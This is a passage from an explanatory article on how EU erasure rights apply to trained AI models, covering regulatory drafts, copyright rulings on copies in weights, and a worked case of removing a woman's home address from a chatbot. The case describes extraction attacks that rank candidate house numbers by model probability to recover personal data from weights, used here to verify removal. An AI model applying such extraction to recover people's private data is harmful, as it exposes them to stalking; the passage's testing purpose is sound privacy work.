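The Council of the EU came closer to endorsing suppression in its May draft, though only for sensitive data, such as information on health or religion, that a developer collected by accident. The developer would have to erase such data on finding them. If erasure would require re-engineering the model, the developer could instead protect the data from being used in outputs or disclosed to third parties. This works for a hosted model with a good filter, but it's hard to see how it could work for published weights, because publishing the file makes everything in it available to third parties.

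Some researchers prefer to deal with the problem before training. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report supported by Amazon, Apple and Microsoft among others, argues that the right to erasure assumes operations that a company can identify and reverse, while a trained model spreads information across its weights. It concludes that developers must build compliance into a model's design. The experiments on removal after training support this conclusion, but changing how models are designed doesn't help someone whose address is already in one.

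A regulator can also order a company to erase part or all of a dataset, or the model itself. The EDPB lists these powers for cases of unlawful training and asks regulators to keep their orders proportionate, taking technical and financial feasibility into account. Cost can therefore influence the remedy, even though it gives a company no exception under Article 17. In the US, for example, the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum in 2021 to delete face-recognition models developed with users' pictures.

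### Copyright and copies in the weights

Copyright law raises a similar question, whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work. Two courts gave different answers in November 2025. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the photographs. A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs, since simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce them.

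The two rulings, both at first instance, concerned different kinds of model and different national laws. The Munich court treated extraction with text-only access as evidence about the weights. On its reasoning, a filter that blocks the lyrics would stop the model from reproducing them in its replies but leave the copy in the model. Under the London court's approach, a rights holder has much less reason to ask what is in the weights.

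### A request about a home address

Suppose a woman finds that a chatbot gives strangers her home address. She objects to the company's use of her data, explains that a former partner is looking for her, and asks for erasure. She includes the prompt that produced the address, as the EDPB encourages companies to let people do. The company has one month to respond and can extend this by two months if the request is complex.

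The company first searches its training data and finds 14 pages with her address. It deletes them from its datasets so that future models won't learn from them, and filters the address out of the chatbot's replies the same day. The filter has to recognise the address, so the company must keep some form of it. Storing a scrambled fingerprint instead of the text helps only a little, because anyone who has the list of fingerprints and knows her road can compute the fingerprint of every house on that road and look for a match.

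The company then alters the weights and samples 1,000 replies from the altered model with the filter off. None contains the address. The bound from Scholten and colleagues puts the leak rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for that prompt and that level of access.

For the direct-extraction test, the company uses the model's weights. Her road has 400 houses, and the testers measure the probability the model assigns to each house number after her name and the name of the road. This is the data-owner case that Patil and colleagues described. Her number ranks ninth, so an attacker prepared to try the 20 top-ranked houses would find her. If the model held no information about her address and her number were equally likely to take any rank, it would rank ninth or better only 9 times in 400, or about 2% of the time.

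The testers repeat the measurement with invented names, in case the model ranks that house number highly whatever the name. With those names the number ranks near the middle, so the model probably still contains some information about her. After a second round of removal, her number ranks 170th. A rank of 400th would have been a bad sign, because it could itself reveal the removal. The company also trains a copy of the model on other people's deleted addresses to test whether hers returns, and it does not.

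The company keeps a checkpoint from before the removal in case the new version has problems. No customer can reach it, but an employee could load it and ask for her address. If the checkpoint holds the address, storing the checkpoint is processing her data, and the request covers it too. Keeping the checkpoint also allows the comparison attacks described in *TRACE* and by Wu and colleagues.

Deleting the checkpoint is the simplest solution. If the company needs a fallback, it can apply the same removal to the old version, test it in the same way and delete the original. Otherwise, if the company went back to the old version after a software fault, it would again be using a model that contains her address, perhaps without anyone noticing. If she is suing the company, it may have to keep the original as evidence. The exception for legal claims can cover that, but it wouldn't justify leaving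 the file where engineers can use it for other work.

A business partner may also run its own copy of the old weights. Article 19 requires the developer to tell recipients of her data about the erasure unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and the EDPB notes that this duty may apply between a model's developer and a company that deploys it. If the developer had published the weights, Article 17 would require it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers who are processing her address. It could post a notice and a corrected model, but it could not know who still had the old one.
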